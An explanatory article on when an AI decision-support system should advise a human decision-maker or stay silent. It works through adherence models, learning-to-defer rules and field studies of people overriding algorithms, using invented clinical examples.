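# Advise or Defer: When an AI Decision-Support System Should Leave a Step to the Human

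## The choice between advising and deferring

A decision-support system is a program that suggests actions to a person who makes the final decision. For example, a clinician treating a hospital patient for an infection chooses each morning between antibiotic tablets and an intravenous drip. The program reads the same chart and either proposes a treatment, which she can accept or reject, or proposes nothing, in which case she does what she would have done without it. Researchers call the first option *advising* and the second *deferring*.

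*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to doubt that advising every morning is harmless. People often reject a machine's advice, so advice chosen on the assumption that they will follow it may not be the best to give. People who are doing well may also want help only at critical moments. The program therefore has to choose which mornings to give advice, and to do that it needs some measure of what a suggestion is worth on each one.

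### The treatment as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually model a task with many steps as a Markov decision process (MDP). Here the *state* is the patient's condition on a given morning, and the *action* is that day's treatment. After each action, the patient moves to a new state with some probability. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the patient got there. A *reward* is a number that scores each day. Chen and colleagues also fix a *horizon*, the number of steps after which the task ends.

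A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The clinician's *default policy*, written π_H, describes what she does when the program gives no advice.

Here is a two-day version with invented numbers. The patient starts in a borderline condition and on day 2 is either stable or worse.

| Morning | Treatment | Reward that day | Chance of being worse on day 2 |
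|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, borderline | tablets | 5 | 50% |
| Day 1, borderline | drip | 3 | 10% |
| Day 2, stable | tablets | 10 | |
| Day 2, stable | drip | 8 | |
| Day 2, worse | tablets | 0 | |
| Day 2, worse | drip | 4 | |

Suppose that a clinician deciding on her own always keeps a stable patient on tablets, gives a borderline patient tablets three-quarters of the time, and gives a worse patient the drip half the time.

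The *value* V of a state is the expected total reward from that state to the end of the task under a stated policy. The *action value* Q is the same total after a given first action, with the stated policy taking over from the next step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

In words: today's reward, plus the value of each possible state tomorrow weighted by its probability. The calculation runs backwards from the last day. Under the default policy a stable patient on day 2 is worth 10, and a worse patient is worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2. On day 1, then, with the default policy to follow:

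- Q(borderline, tablets) = 5 + 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 2 = 11
- Q(borderline, drip) = 3 + 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 2 = 12.2

The drip has the higher value overall, although tablets have the higher reward on the day. Weighting the two values by how often the clinician chooses each treatment gives the value of the borderline state under her default policy, V = 0.75 · 11 + 0.25 · 12.2 = 11.3.

If the best possible policy takes over on day 2, a worse patient always gets the drip and is worth 4, so the action values on day 1 become 12 for tablets and 12.4 for the drip. The best achievable total is therefore 12.4. The clinician's default falls 1.1 short, and this difference is the default's *suboptimality gap*.

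The drip's lead over tablets is 1.2 if the default policy is used afterwards but only 0.4 if the best policy is used, because good care on day 2 repairs much of the damage from a poor choice on day 1. An action value therefore means little unless the reader knows which policy is used for the rest of the task.

### What silence today does to tomorrow

If the program defers on day 1, the patient has a 40% chance of being worse on day 2 (0.75 · 0.5 + 0.25 · 0.1), compared with 10% if the patient gets the drip. Deferring on day 1 therefore affects the patient's likely condition when the clinician and the program face the case again on day 2.

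How much that matters depends on what happens on day 2. Suppose the program defers on day 1 and the patient then gets the best treatment on day 2, perhaps because the program advises it and the clinician follows the advice. The expected total is 0.75 · 12 + 0.25 · 12.4 = 12.1, only 0.3 below the best. If nobody intervenes on day 2 either, deferring on day 1 lowers the expected total by 0.9, from 12.2 to 11.3. So the program cannot estimate the value of advising on day 1 without some assumption about what will happen on day 2.

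A single classification has no such link. How well a radiologist reads one X-ray does not change the next one.

### Three arrangements that share a vocabulary

In the hospital example, the machine advises and the human decides. The main formal model of advising and deferring, by Chen and colleagues, divides the roles the same way. The machine takes the human's default policy as fixed and tries to improve the result. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) also uses this division, with a recommendation policy for the algorithm and a "baseline policy", its term for the default, for the person. The machine defers by proposing nothing and letting the human follow the default policy for one step.

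Other systems allow the machine to override the human. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a study of chess, uses a gating function to set the probability of overriding the player in each position and an override policy to choose the move. In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (2021), the program sees the user's input before choosing an action, and its action counts as an intervention only if it differs from the user's. Both papers limit how often the machine may intervene. The person cannot veto an override, so the designer need not consider whether she will comply. In such a system, deferring means letting her action stand.

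In the remaining arrangement, the machine acts and may hand over control. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, start from a fixed, machine-learned treatment policy and add one action to its list. When the program selects that action, the step follows the clinician's policy instead. They also call this deferring, but "handing over control" is less confusing, because here the program brings the human in, whereas an adviser defers by staying silent.

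The arrangements also differ in which choice they penalize or reward. In one version of their model, Chen and colleagues apply a penalty each time the machine advises, since constant advice annoys people. Joshi and colleagues instead penalize deferring, because a clinician's time is expensive. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020), which concerns antibiotic prescriptions, adds a bonus to the reward whenever the algorithm leaves the choice to the doctor, because one might want the algorithm to decide only where doctors are particularly likely to pick an ineffective drug. A result about when to defer can therefore mean something entirely different from one paper to the next, depending on who acts by default and which choice is penalized or rewarded.

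The word "advice" is also ambiguous. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean extra information, such as a retrieved document, that the system obtains for whichever expert will make the prediction.

### Learning to defer on a single case

Most work on *learning to defer* concerns one prediction at a time. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) classes it as delegation, in which each case goes to either the model or the person, and separates it from assistance, in which the model's output informs a person's decision. Learning to defer is therefore a single-step version of the handover arrangement.

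The system has two parts, a classifier that labels the case and a *rejector* that determines whether the classifier or a human expert labels it. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state the best rule for a given classifier: pass the case on when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the fee for consulting the expert. Suppose a classifier has a 20% chance of mislabelling an X-ray, a radiologist has a 10% chance, and every mistake counts as a loss of 1. The system should pass the X-ray on if the radiologist's fee is 0.05 and keep it if the fee is 0.15. With no fee, the rule reduces to choosing whichever of the two is more likely to be right, as Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. The idea grew out of Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can withhold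 an answer. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, explain that the expert's error rate matters too, because a case that is hard for the classifier may be just as hard for the human, whose time is then better spent on a case where she can do better than the classifier.

This rule does not carry over to the ward. Leitão and colleagues point out that training the classifier and the rejector together can leave the classifier weak on the cases it will pass on. That is sensible if a human will handle those cases alone, but it leaves the program with nothing useful to suggest when a clinician might want a second opinion on them.

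The other reason is that one day's decision can affect later days. Joshi and colleagues built a small simulation in which one state carries a heavy penalty, and the machine's policy makes its mistakes a few states earlier, where the rewards still look fine. A version of their method that judged each step by its immediate reward handed over control only in the penalised state, after the harm was done. The version that counted later rewards handed over control earlier, in the states where the mistakes happen. They designed the simulation to have this delayed penalty, so it shows that single-step rules can fail but not that they usually do. In their diabetes simulator, where treatments show their effects quickly, the single-step version did almost as well as the one that counted later rewards.

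### Horvitz's expected-utility rule

Research on when a program should help and when it should keep quiet predates learning to defer. In 1999, Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* treated this choice as a problem of expected utility. In a mixed-initiative interface, the user and the program can each start an action. Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook that read an incoming email and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

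Horvitz assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to each combination of what the program does and whether the user has the goal. Invented numbers again show how the rule works:

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

The expected utility of acting is p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p. Doing nothing has expected utility 0.4p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p. If those were the only options, the program should act once p passes 0.625, where the two utilities are equal. Asking has utility 0.8 whatever the user wants, and adding it as an option replaces the single threshold with two. The program should do nothing when p is below 1/3, ask when p is between 1/3 and 0.8, and act when p is above 0.8.

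The threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in another task, because unwanted help does more harm then. If the user is in a hurry, going without help does more harm, so the threshold falls. LookOut let users set the utilities or enter the thresholds directly.

In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) consider this foundational work on AI assistance, but object that someone has to specify the penalty for over-advising explicitly. Someone also has to specify the 0.4 in the table, which is the utility of doing nothing for a user who wants the appointment. It represents everything she would manage without help, and Horvitz's rule takes it as given. For a patient treated over several days, the corresponding number is the value of the clinician's default policy from that morning on, and computing it requires a model of how the clinician acts without advice.

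## Modelling the human: default behaviour and adherence

When the program makes no suggestion, the clinician follows her default policy π_H. When it makes one, she sometimes departs from that policy, and her *adherence* describes how often. A designer needs to estimate both. Adherence is harder to specify, partly because researchers use the same word and the same Greek letter for two different quantities.

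### Where the default policy loses value

The clinician's suboptimality gap of 1.1 for the borderline patient does not show which morning the loss comes from. *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (McLaughlin and Sinchaisri, 2026) divides the gap by step, using the *potential* of a policy, defined as the value the policy loses at a given point if the best policy takes over from the next step. On day 1 the clinician's potential is 0.3, the loss from following her default that morning and the best policy afterwards. On day 2, the value for a worse patient is 4 with the best treatment and 2 under her default, so her potential there is 2, and 40% of her patients reach that state. She already gives stable patients the best treatment, so she loses nothing on them. The gap always equals the expected sum of the potentials along the path that the default policy produces,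 which here is 0.3 + 0.4 · 2 = 1.1. Most of this clinician's loss comes from day 2, even though fewer than half of her patients reach the worse state.

Models differ in what the human's default behaviour can depend on. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet assume that the human behaves the same way whenever a state recurs. Chen and colleagues also let the default change with the step, which would suit a clinician who grows more cautious towards the end of a patient's stay. In McLaughlin and Sinchaisri's model, it can depend on the whole history, including earlier advice. A more flexible default is more realistic, but it takes more data to estimate.

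The gap also depends on what the reward leaves out. A clinician who avoids the drip because it keeps patients in bed will look suboptimal if the reward counts only the infection.

### Estimating the default policy

If the hospital has records from before it installed the program, the designer can estimate the rate by counting. If the records list tablets on 300 of 400 borderline mornings, the estimate is 75%, with a typical error of about two percentage points. With only 20 borderline mornings, the typical error rises to about ten points.

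McLaughlin and Sinchaisri estimated players' default behaviour from unadvised rounds of an experimental game in which they drive an electric car along a route and decide where to stop and how much to charge. The 490 players got no advice in their first two rounds, which gave 980 runs. At the start of the route they added 38% of a full battery on average, when 28% was optimal. Two exits later they added 22%, when 49% was optimal. Their default took 1,347 minutes of game time, 223 more than the optimum of 1,124. The manuscript is still under review, and its figure for the optimum counts 60 minutes for three stops that add 30 minutes each, so the gap is only approximate. Practice alone may also have changed how the players behaved after these first two rounds.

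Counting how often people chose each action in each state fails when states rarely repeat, as with real patients' charts. The usual remedy is to train a model to imitate people. The model takes a state as input and outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probabilities of the actions people actually chose. It can make predictions for states that nobody has recorded because it treats similar states alike, but those states may differ in ways that matter to a clinician.

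The model also has to get the probability of each choice right, not just identify the most likely one. A model that returned only the clinician's favourite treatment would predict that she always gives borderline patients tablets, which would put the value of that state at 11 instead of 11.3. Pooling data from several clinicians causes another error. Suppose one doctor always gives worse patients the drip and a colleague never does. A model trained on equal numbers of cases from both would predict that each gives it half the time. Ensuring that a worse patient gets the drip would gain nothing with the first doctor and 4 points with the second, but the pooled model puts the gain at 2 for both.

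A designer who does not trust a single estimate can work with a set of plausible defaults. Here, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet look for the recommendations that do best under the least favourable default in the set. They prove that these recommendations can still be computed efficiently if the range of plausible behaviour in each state is independent of the range in every other state and the shape of each range meets some mild conditions.

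### When the records already contain advice

Suppose the program has run for a year, advising the drip for every borderline patient. The clinician takes the advice half the time. The rest of the time she follows her default and gives the drip in a quarter of those cases. The records then show the drip on 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.25 = 62.5% of borderline mornings.

A designer who mistakes her behaviour with advice for her default policy will value the borderline state at 11.75 instead of 11.3, and so will underestimate how much help she needs. His estimate of her adherence will be even further off. He will compare how often she uses the drip with advice to how often he believes she uses it without advice, find 62.5% in both cases, and conclude that the advice has no effect. If he then switches the program off, her use of the drip will fall back to 25%.

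The remedy is to use mornings on which the program gave no advice, but it matters why it gave none. If it gave none only when it predicted that the clinician would do well, data from those mornings will overstate how well she usually does without advice. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri suggest three sources of advice-free data: randomised tests, gradual rollouts and system downtime. Randomised tests are the safest. A gradual rollout may well start with the keenest wards, where clinicians may differ from the rest in both their defaults and their adherence. If a clinician has learned from past advice, even randomly chosen mornings without advice no longer show her original default.

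### Two quantities called adherence

In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's *mixture model*, the human takes the advice with some probability and otherwise acts by default. They call this probability the adherence level and write it θ. Here it is the *acceptance probability*, ψ. If the program advises action a in state s, the human's choices are

- the advised action a: ψ + (1 − ψ) · π_H(a | s)
- any other action b: (1 − ψ) · π_H(b | s)

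The probability of the advised action a has two terms because the human can arrive at a in two ways. She may accept the suggestion, with probability ψ, or ignore it, with probability 1 − ψ, and choose a by default.

Chen and colleagues also use the name adherence level and the letter θ, but their θ is the total probability that the human takes the advised action, for whatever reason. The other actions share what is left in proportion to their default probabilities:

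- the advised action a: θ
- any other action b: (1 − θ) · π_H(b | s) / (1 − π_H(a | s))

Setting the two expressions for the advised action equal gives the relation between them:

θ = ψ + (1 − ψ) · π_H(a | s)

Therefore 1 − θ = (1 − ψ)(1 − π_H(a | s)). Substituting this into Chen and colleagues' expression for the other actions cancels the denominator and leaves (1 − ψ) · π_H(b | s), as in the mixture model. So the two descriptions agree on every action as long as θ is at least the default probability of the advised action.

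They differ when θ is smaller. For example, with an injection as a third treatment, the clinician's default for some patient might be tablets 60%, drip 25% and injection 15%. The program advises the drip.

| Treatment | No advice | Drip advised, ψ = 0.4 (θ = 0.55) | Drip advised, θ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 60% | 36% | 72% |
| Drip | 25% | 55% | 10% |
| Injection | 15% | 9% | 18% |

Both models fit the middle case. In the last column, the suggestion makes the clinician less likely to give the drip than if the program had said nothing. To fit this, the mixture model would need ψ = (0.10 − 0.25) / 0.75 = −0.2, but ψ is a probability and can't be negative. In that model, advice has no effect when ψ = 0 and makes the advised action more likely when ψ is higher. Only Chen and colleagues' definition can represent a person who reacts against advice.

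This extra freedom makes the choice of θ important. Suppose a designer sets θ to 0.5 in every state. Where the clinician's default chance of taking the advised action is 10%, she accepts advice about 44% of the time. Where the default chance is 50%, advice has no effect, and where it is 90%, advice lowers it to 50%. Chen and colleagues let θ vary with the state and the advised action, which avoids the problem if the estimates are good. Their formula also fails when the default probability of the advised action is exactly 1, because no other action is left to receive the remaining probability.

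ψ can differ between states without difficulty, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that doctors may be quicker to disregard an algorithm when a patient is critically ill. It might also differ between actions, since a small change of dose is easier to accept than a drastic one, but giving each action its own ψ in the mixture formula can produce probabilities that do not add up to 1. Suppose, with the original two treatments, that ψ is 0.5 for the drip and 0.9 for tablets. When the program advises the drip, the formula gives the drip 62.5% and tablets 7.5%, which leaves 30% of mornings unaccounted for. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet avoid this by using only the ψ of the advised action, so the human follows the advice with that probability and otherwise takes her default action. They work this out for a default that always picks the same action in a given state.

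### What the human was about to do

Both models ignore what the human intended to do when the advice arrived, but McLaughlin and Sinchaisri include it. In their model, the human first chooses a default action, then sees the recommendation and accepts it with a probability that depends on the recommended action, the default action and everything that has happened so far. They call this rule the *compliance function*. If the probability is the same ψ in every situation, the result is the mixture model.

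Suppose again that the clinician has three treatments to choose from. When advised to use the drip, she accepts 30% of the time if she was about to give tablets, and 80% of the time if she was about to give an injection. She then uses the drip 0.25 + 0.6 · 0.3 + 0.15 · 0.8 = 55% of the time, the same total as in the table. But she gives tablets 42% of the time and an injection 3% of the time, where the mixture model gave 36% and 9%. If tablets are the dangerous choice for this patient, two clinicians with the same θ get quite different benefits from the same advice.

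The model assumes that recommending an action can only make that action more likely and every other action less likely, which excludes clinicians who react against advice. It also assumes that a recommendation affects the patient only through the treatment the clinician chooses. That assumption would fail if a recommendation led the clinician to examine the patient again and catch something else.

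McLaughlin and Sinchaisri estimate the model in three steps:

1. From runs without recommendations, estimate the default policy by counting how often the human takes each action.
2. From runs with recommendations, fit the compliance function. They propose, for example, a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns features of the situation into a probability, and they choose the settings that make the recorded choices most likely.
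3. Simulate a new recommendation policy with the estimated human and a known model of the environment, and calculate what it would achieve.

Fitting the compliance function is the awkward step, because once the clinician has seen the advice, nobody can observe what she would have done without it. If the program advises the drip and she gives it, she may have changed her mind or may have planned to give it all along. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that adherence and non-adherence look identical when the advice matches the default.

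Her refusals are more informative because, under the model's assumptions, a clinician who gives tablets after advice to use the drip must have intended tablets from the start. She intends tablets 60% of the time and still gives them 42% of the time after the advice, so when she intends tablets she refuses the advice 0.42 / 0.60 = 70% of the time and accepts it 30% of the time. When she intends injections, she refuses 0.03 / 0.15 = 20% of the time and accepts 80% of the time. Calculating these acceptance probabilities requires the 60% and the 15%, which come from the advice-free records. With many kinds of patient and long histories, few situations repeat exactly, so the designer has to rely on a formula such as the logistic regression to generalise from one situation to another.

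McLaughlin and Sinchaisri measure compliance in the charging game more crudely, counting a player as compliant if the chosen action is at most 5 minutes slower than the best one. Compliance was 82% when the advice gave an exact amount, such as "exit and charge 45%", 51% when it gave only a strategy, such as charging for this segment and the next, and 64% when it gave the strategy with an instruction to assume the worst traffic. This measure includes players who would have chosen well without the advice and excludes those who accept the strategy but misjudge the amount, so part of the difference may come from poor arithmetic rather than refusal.

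### Why people refuse, and when it matters

The mixture model leaves out the clinician's reasons for refusing a recommendation. She may distrust algorithms, care about side effects that the program ignores, or have seen something that is not in the chart. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet examine which models of her behaviour lead to the same best recommendations as the mixture model.

In one account, the clinician accepts the advice at random each morning, with probability ψ. They prove that the best achievable total is then the same as in the mixture model. The proof allows a sceptical mood to affect how she would respond in every state on a given morning, but her decisions on different mornings must be independent. In support of this account, they cite a 2023 model by de Véricourt and Gurkan, in which even a rational person's opinion of a machine can swing back and forth forever, so that she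 accepts advice one day and rejects it another in the same situation.

Real people are often more consistent than that. Suppose that half of all clinicians always follow the program and half never do, and that the program advises the best treatment on both days of the two-day example. The followers achieve 12.4 and the others 11.3, an average of 11.85. If every clinician instead decides afresh each morning with ψ = 0.5, acceptance still averages 50%, but the expected total is 12.0. The total is higher because when a patient gets worse after a refusal on day 1, a clinician who decides afresh has an even chance of accepting the suggestion on day 2, while one who never follows the program will refuse again.

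The best advice is the same in both versions of this small example, but that is not guaranteed in general. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave two cases unresolved, both with random human responses. In one, the response in each state is drawn once and repeated whenever that state returns. In the other, it is drawn once for the whole task, as with the two kinds of clinician. This gap matters in practice because a program used across a whole ward will advise people with settled habits.

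Their other account is *adversarial*. It supposes that the human's acceptance probability can be anything from ψ up to 1 and always takes the value that does the most harm. They consider four versions, in which this hostile choice may

- change freely with the state and the time
- depend only on the state
- depend only on the time
- be one number throughout

All four versions have the same worst case, the lowest permitted acceptance probability, and the best recommendations from the mixture model are optimal in each. Following one of these recommendations is at least as good as the default when later steps are taken into account, so accepting more often does no harm. This result holds only for the best recommendations. With badly chosen advice, accepting more often can lower the total over several steps, and the four versions can give different answers.

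The same reasoning applies when a designer does not know ψ exactly. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that if ψ lies in an interval, the recommendations that are best for its lowest value also have the best guaranteed result over the whole interval. The designer therefore needs only a reliable lower bound, which is easier to get than a precise estimate. This approach is cautious, so people who turn out to be more receptive might have done better with different advice.

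The worst outcome is much harder to find if the clinician will change her practice in only a few situations, say at most k of the possible states, as she plausibly might. The designer then has to work out which k or fewer states would do the most harm if she followed the advice there. Following advice in one state changes which other states patients reach, so he cannot judge the states one at a time, and with 50 states and k = 10 there are more than ten billion ways to choose exactly ten. A large number of combinations does not by itself make a problem hard, but Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that this one is. Even approximating the worst outcome beyond a certain accuracy is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which very few computer scientists believe. This is true even of evaluating one fixed set of recommendations, before searching for a better one. They also give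 an exact formulation for standard optimisation software, which may be practical for small problems.

### Overriding in the field

Kesavan and Kushwaha ran a field experiment at a retailer of car spare parts, where merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's summary, the merchants overrode it 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. The abstract of *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) reports that merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet read this as a sign that merchants know more than the tool when it has little sales history to work from.

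These figures do not translate directly into ψ or the value of advice. The merchants let the tool's recommendation stand 28.76% of the time, which is a θ averaged over many decisions. Some of those recommendations must have matched what they would have done anyway, so in the mixture model ψ is lower than 28.76%, perhaps much lower. The 5.77% compares overriding with the tool's own decisions. Deciding whether a program should stay silent requires a comparison with how the merchants would have done with no tool, which this figure does not provide.

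The variation with product age is a problem for any model with a single ψ, because it suggests that a refusal is worth more in some states than in others. A refusal may also be worth more from some people than from others. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studies judges who see an algorithm's recommendation when they decide on bail. It finds that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of that 90% made overrides no better than random ones. An average over all judges would hide the minority whose overrides are worth having.

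Override rates vary widely between settings. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers at Alibaba's warehouses departed from the algorithm's instructions on 5.8% of packages. Drivers appear to depart from route advice more often. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri cite a 2012 study by Kerkman and colleagues in which 40% to 70% of drivers complied, depending on the kind of advice. Partial adherence also occurs outside algorithmic advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that the World Health Organization has put long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness as low as 50%.

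The Alibaba team then tested an algorithm that accounted for packers' behaviour. Packers sometimes departed from the original recommendations because they had information the algorithm lacked, for instance that an item would fold or compress into a smaller box. At other times they took a larger box than instructed, possibly to save themselves effort. The new algorithm predicted which orders packers were likely to change and adjusted the recommended box for those orders. Sun and colleagues randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one. Among the targeted packages, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Another version of the abstract, listed under Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), gives the drop in switching as 30.1% to 24.5%.

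Because the assignment was random, the new recommendations probably caused the faster packing. But the drop in switching does not show that packers became more willing to take advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a packer's acceptance probability ψ stays at 0.6 and that she would pick the originally recommended box 25% of the time by default. She then departs from the recommendation in 0.4 · 0.75 = 30% of cases. If the new algorithm recommends a box she would pick 40% of the time by default, she departs in 0.4 · 0.6 = 24%. The rate falls only because the new recommendation is more likely to match what she would have done anyway.

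## Comparing the two options at a single step

The designer can use estimates of the clinician's default policy and her adherence to work out what a suggestion is worth on a particular morning. Chen and colleagues do this by defining an MDP for the machine with the same states as the human's. The machine can choose any of the human's actions or *defer*. When it chooses "drip", it advises the drip, and the effect on the patient depends on what the clinician does next. The machine's reward for that advice is therefore an average of the human's rewards, weighted by how likely she is to take each action after hearing it. Its transition probabilities are averaged in the same way.

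If the clinician accepts advice half the time (ψ = 0.5), advising the drip for the borderline patient raises the clinician's use of it from 25% to 62.5%, as before, and advising tablets lowers it to 12.5%. On day 2 the program will advise the drip for a sicker patient, who then gets it 75% of the time and whose case has a value of 3.

| Machine's choice on day 1 | Expected reward that day | Chance of being worse on day 2 | Expected total |
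|---|---|---|---|
| Advise the drip | 3.75 | 25% | 12.0 |
| Defer | 4.5 | 40% | 11.7 |
| Advise tablets | 4.75 | 45% | 11.6 |

Advising the drip beats deferring by 0.3. The machine's problem is an ordinary MDP, so the usual methods will find its best policy, working back from the last day as before. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* averages the rewards and transitions in the same way but needs no separate action for deferring, because in the mixture model, recommending what the human does by default has exactly the same effect as giving no advice.

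### What one suggestion adds

A short formula for the gain from advising follows from Chen and colleagues' definitions. Fix the policy that will apply from the next step on, whatever it is, and let Q(b) be the value if the human takes action b now. Suppose the machine is considering whether to advise action a. Write Q̄ for the average value of all the other actions, weighted by how often she chooses each of them by default. Then

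- deferring is worth π_H(a | s) · Q(a) + (1 − π_H(a | s)) · Q̄
- advising a is worth θ · Q(a) + (1 − θ) · Q̄

The same Q̄ appears in both lines because, in this model, advice changes how often she takes a but leaves the proportions among the other actions alone. Subtracting one line from the other gives

gain = (θ − π_H(a | s)) · (Q(a) − Q̄)

The left-hand bracket is the change in her behaviour, and the right-hand bracket is the difference in value, Q, between the two treatments. For the borderline patient, Q is 12.3 for the drip and 11.5 for tablets, so the gain is (0.625 − 0.25) · 0.8 = 0.3, as in the table.

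Under the mixture model the formula becomes simpler still. There, θ − π_H(a | s) equals ψ · (1 − π_H(a | s)), and multiplying Q(a) − Q̄ by 1 − π_H(a | s) gives the difference between Q(a) and the expected value of her default choice. So

gain = ψ · (Q(a) − Σ π_H(b | s) · Q(b))

where the sum runs over all her actions, including a. This is also a derivation, from Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's definition of the mixture. It says that a suggestion is worth the amount she would lose by acting on her own this morning, multiplied by the chance that she accepts.

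Both formulas use a fixed assumption about how later steps will be handled. The gain of 0.3 is correct only if the program will also advise on day 2. If the program will be switched off by then, the same suggestion on day 1 is worth 0.45, because nobody will help a patient who gets worse. If the patient is certain to get the best treatment on day 2, the suggestion is worth only 0.15.

### Four people and one suggestion

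Suppose that the best action has a value of 1, and that the alternatives average 0.4. Four people with different defaults and different reactions to advice then give these gains:

| Person | Default probability of the best action | θ when advised to take it | Loss from acting by default | Gain from advising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often wrong, usually listens | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Often wrong, rarely listens | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
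| Expert | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Resists advice | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.24 | −0.06 |

Because the gain is a product, advising achieves little when either the person's shortfall or her willingness to listen is small. The expert has the highest θ in the table, but advising her gains only 0.03 because she would choose the best action 90% of the time without advice. Her acceptance probability ψ is 0.5, well above the 0.14 of the person who rarely listens.

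If both people could be persuaded to accept every suggestion, the small gain from advising them would rise to 0.42 for the person who rarely listens, but only to 0.06 for the expert.

Chen and colleagues identify the same two people as cases where the machine need not advise: the near-optimal expert and the poor performer who is unlikely to take the advice. The formula supports this only when advising carries a penalty. Advising either person has a positive gain, so without a penalty the machine would advise both. With a penalty of 0.1 per suggestion, it would advise only the person who is often wrong and usually takes advice.

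Under this formula, the best action can be worse advice than a less valuable action that the clinician is more likely to accept. Suppose the best treatment is worth 1, but the clinician accepts it only 20% of the time because it is so drastic. A milder treatment is worth 0.9, and she accepts it 80% of the time. If her default choice is worth 0.4 on average, advising the drastic treatment gains 0.2 · (1 − 0.4) = 0.12, and advising the milder one gains 0.8 · (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.40.

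### Why deferring needs a reason

In the mixture model, the best action is worth at least as much as any average over actions, and ψ is never negative. So the gain from advising the best action is never below zero. This is true at every step, which means that a machine can advise all the time and lose nothing by it, provided that

- advice is free
- the machine's values are right
- ψ does not depend on past advice

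A machine therefore does better by staying silent only if an assumption in this argument fails. Giving advice may itself carry a penalty, the human may resist it (which the mixture model excludes), she may know something that the machine's values leave out, or advice now may change how she behaves later.

The condition on values is more demanding than it looks, because the "best action" is the best one given how the human will really behave afterwards, including which advice she will refuse. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give an example of what goes wrong when a designer calculates the best action as if she will accept all advice. A doctor can start with a familiar route or a new one, which could represent a newly introduced treatment. The new route gives a slightly higher reward at first and ends just as well if she takes the right next step. By default she takes the wrong one, and the result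 is bad from then on. She doesn't make this mistake after the familiar route.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet discount the future so that each period counts half as much as the one before. The doctor's default is then worth 0.5, and the new route is worth 0.55 if she always follows the advice. If she accepts advice only half the time, recommending the new route at the start and the right step afterwards yields 0.275, because she can start on the unfamiliar route and then reject the program's advice half the time. Recommending the new route beats her default only if she accepts advice more than 95% of the time. Giving the future more weight can make the loss arbitrarily large.

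That example is a deliberate worst case. They also simulated a more ordinary problem, in which an operator decides each period whether to repair an ageing machine or wait. When the operator's default was never to repair, advice that assumed full adherence lost up to 13.34% of the achievable return, but nothing once ψ reached 0.88. With the more sensible default of repairing the machine after it breaks, the largest loss was 4.01%. In all these examples, the remedy is to recalculate the values with the right ψ.

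Recalculating does not help when the clinician knows something that is missing from the chart. If she has just examined the patient and found a reason to avoid the drip, tablets may be the better choice for this patient, regardless of their average value for patients with the same chart. The formula then overstates the gain from advising the drip, and may show a gain where there is a loss.

Steyvers and Mayer's model isolates the effect of advice on later behaviour. The human makes a series of decisions, each correct or incorrect, and the machine's advice is always correct. If she attends to the advice and adheres to it, she is always correct. If she ignores it, she is as likely to be correct as she would have been alone. The gain from advising at a single step is therefore the probability that she adheres times the probability that she would have been wrong alone, which cannot be negative.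 Unless the model includes a penalty for advising, the only possible reason to withhold this advice is its effect on her later adherence.

Advice can also change what the human does before she decides. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person who receives advice and then chooses how much more information to gather, weighing the quality of her decision against the effort. The paper finds that for some decision problems and some levels of effort, advice lowers the quality of the final decision because it changes what she goes on to find out. A clinician may be better off overall because she saved effort, while her patient is worse off. The gain formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that a clinician who rejects the advice acts exactly as she would have without it.

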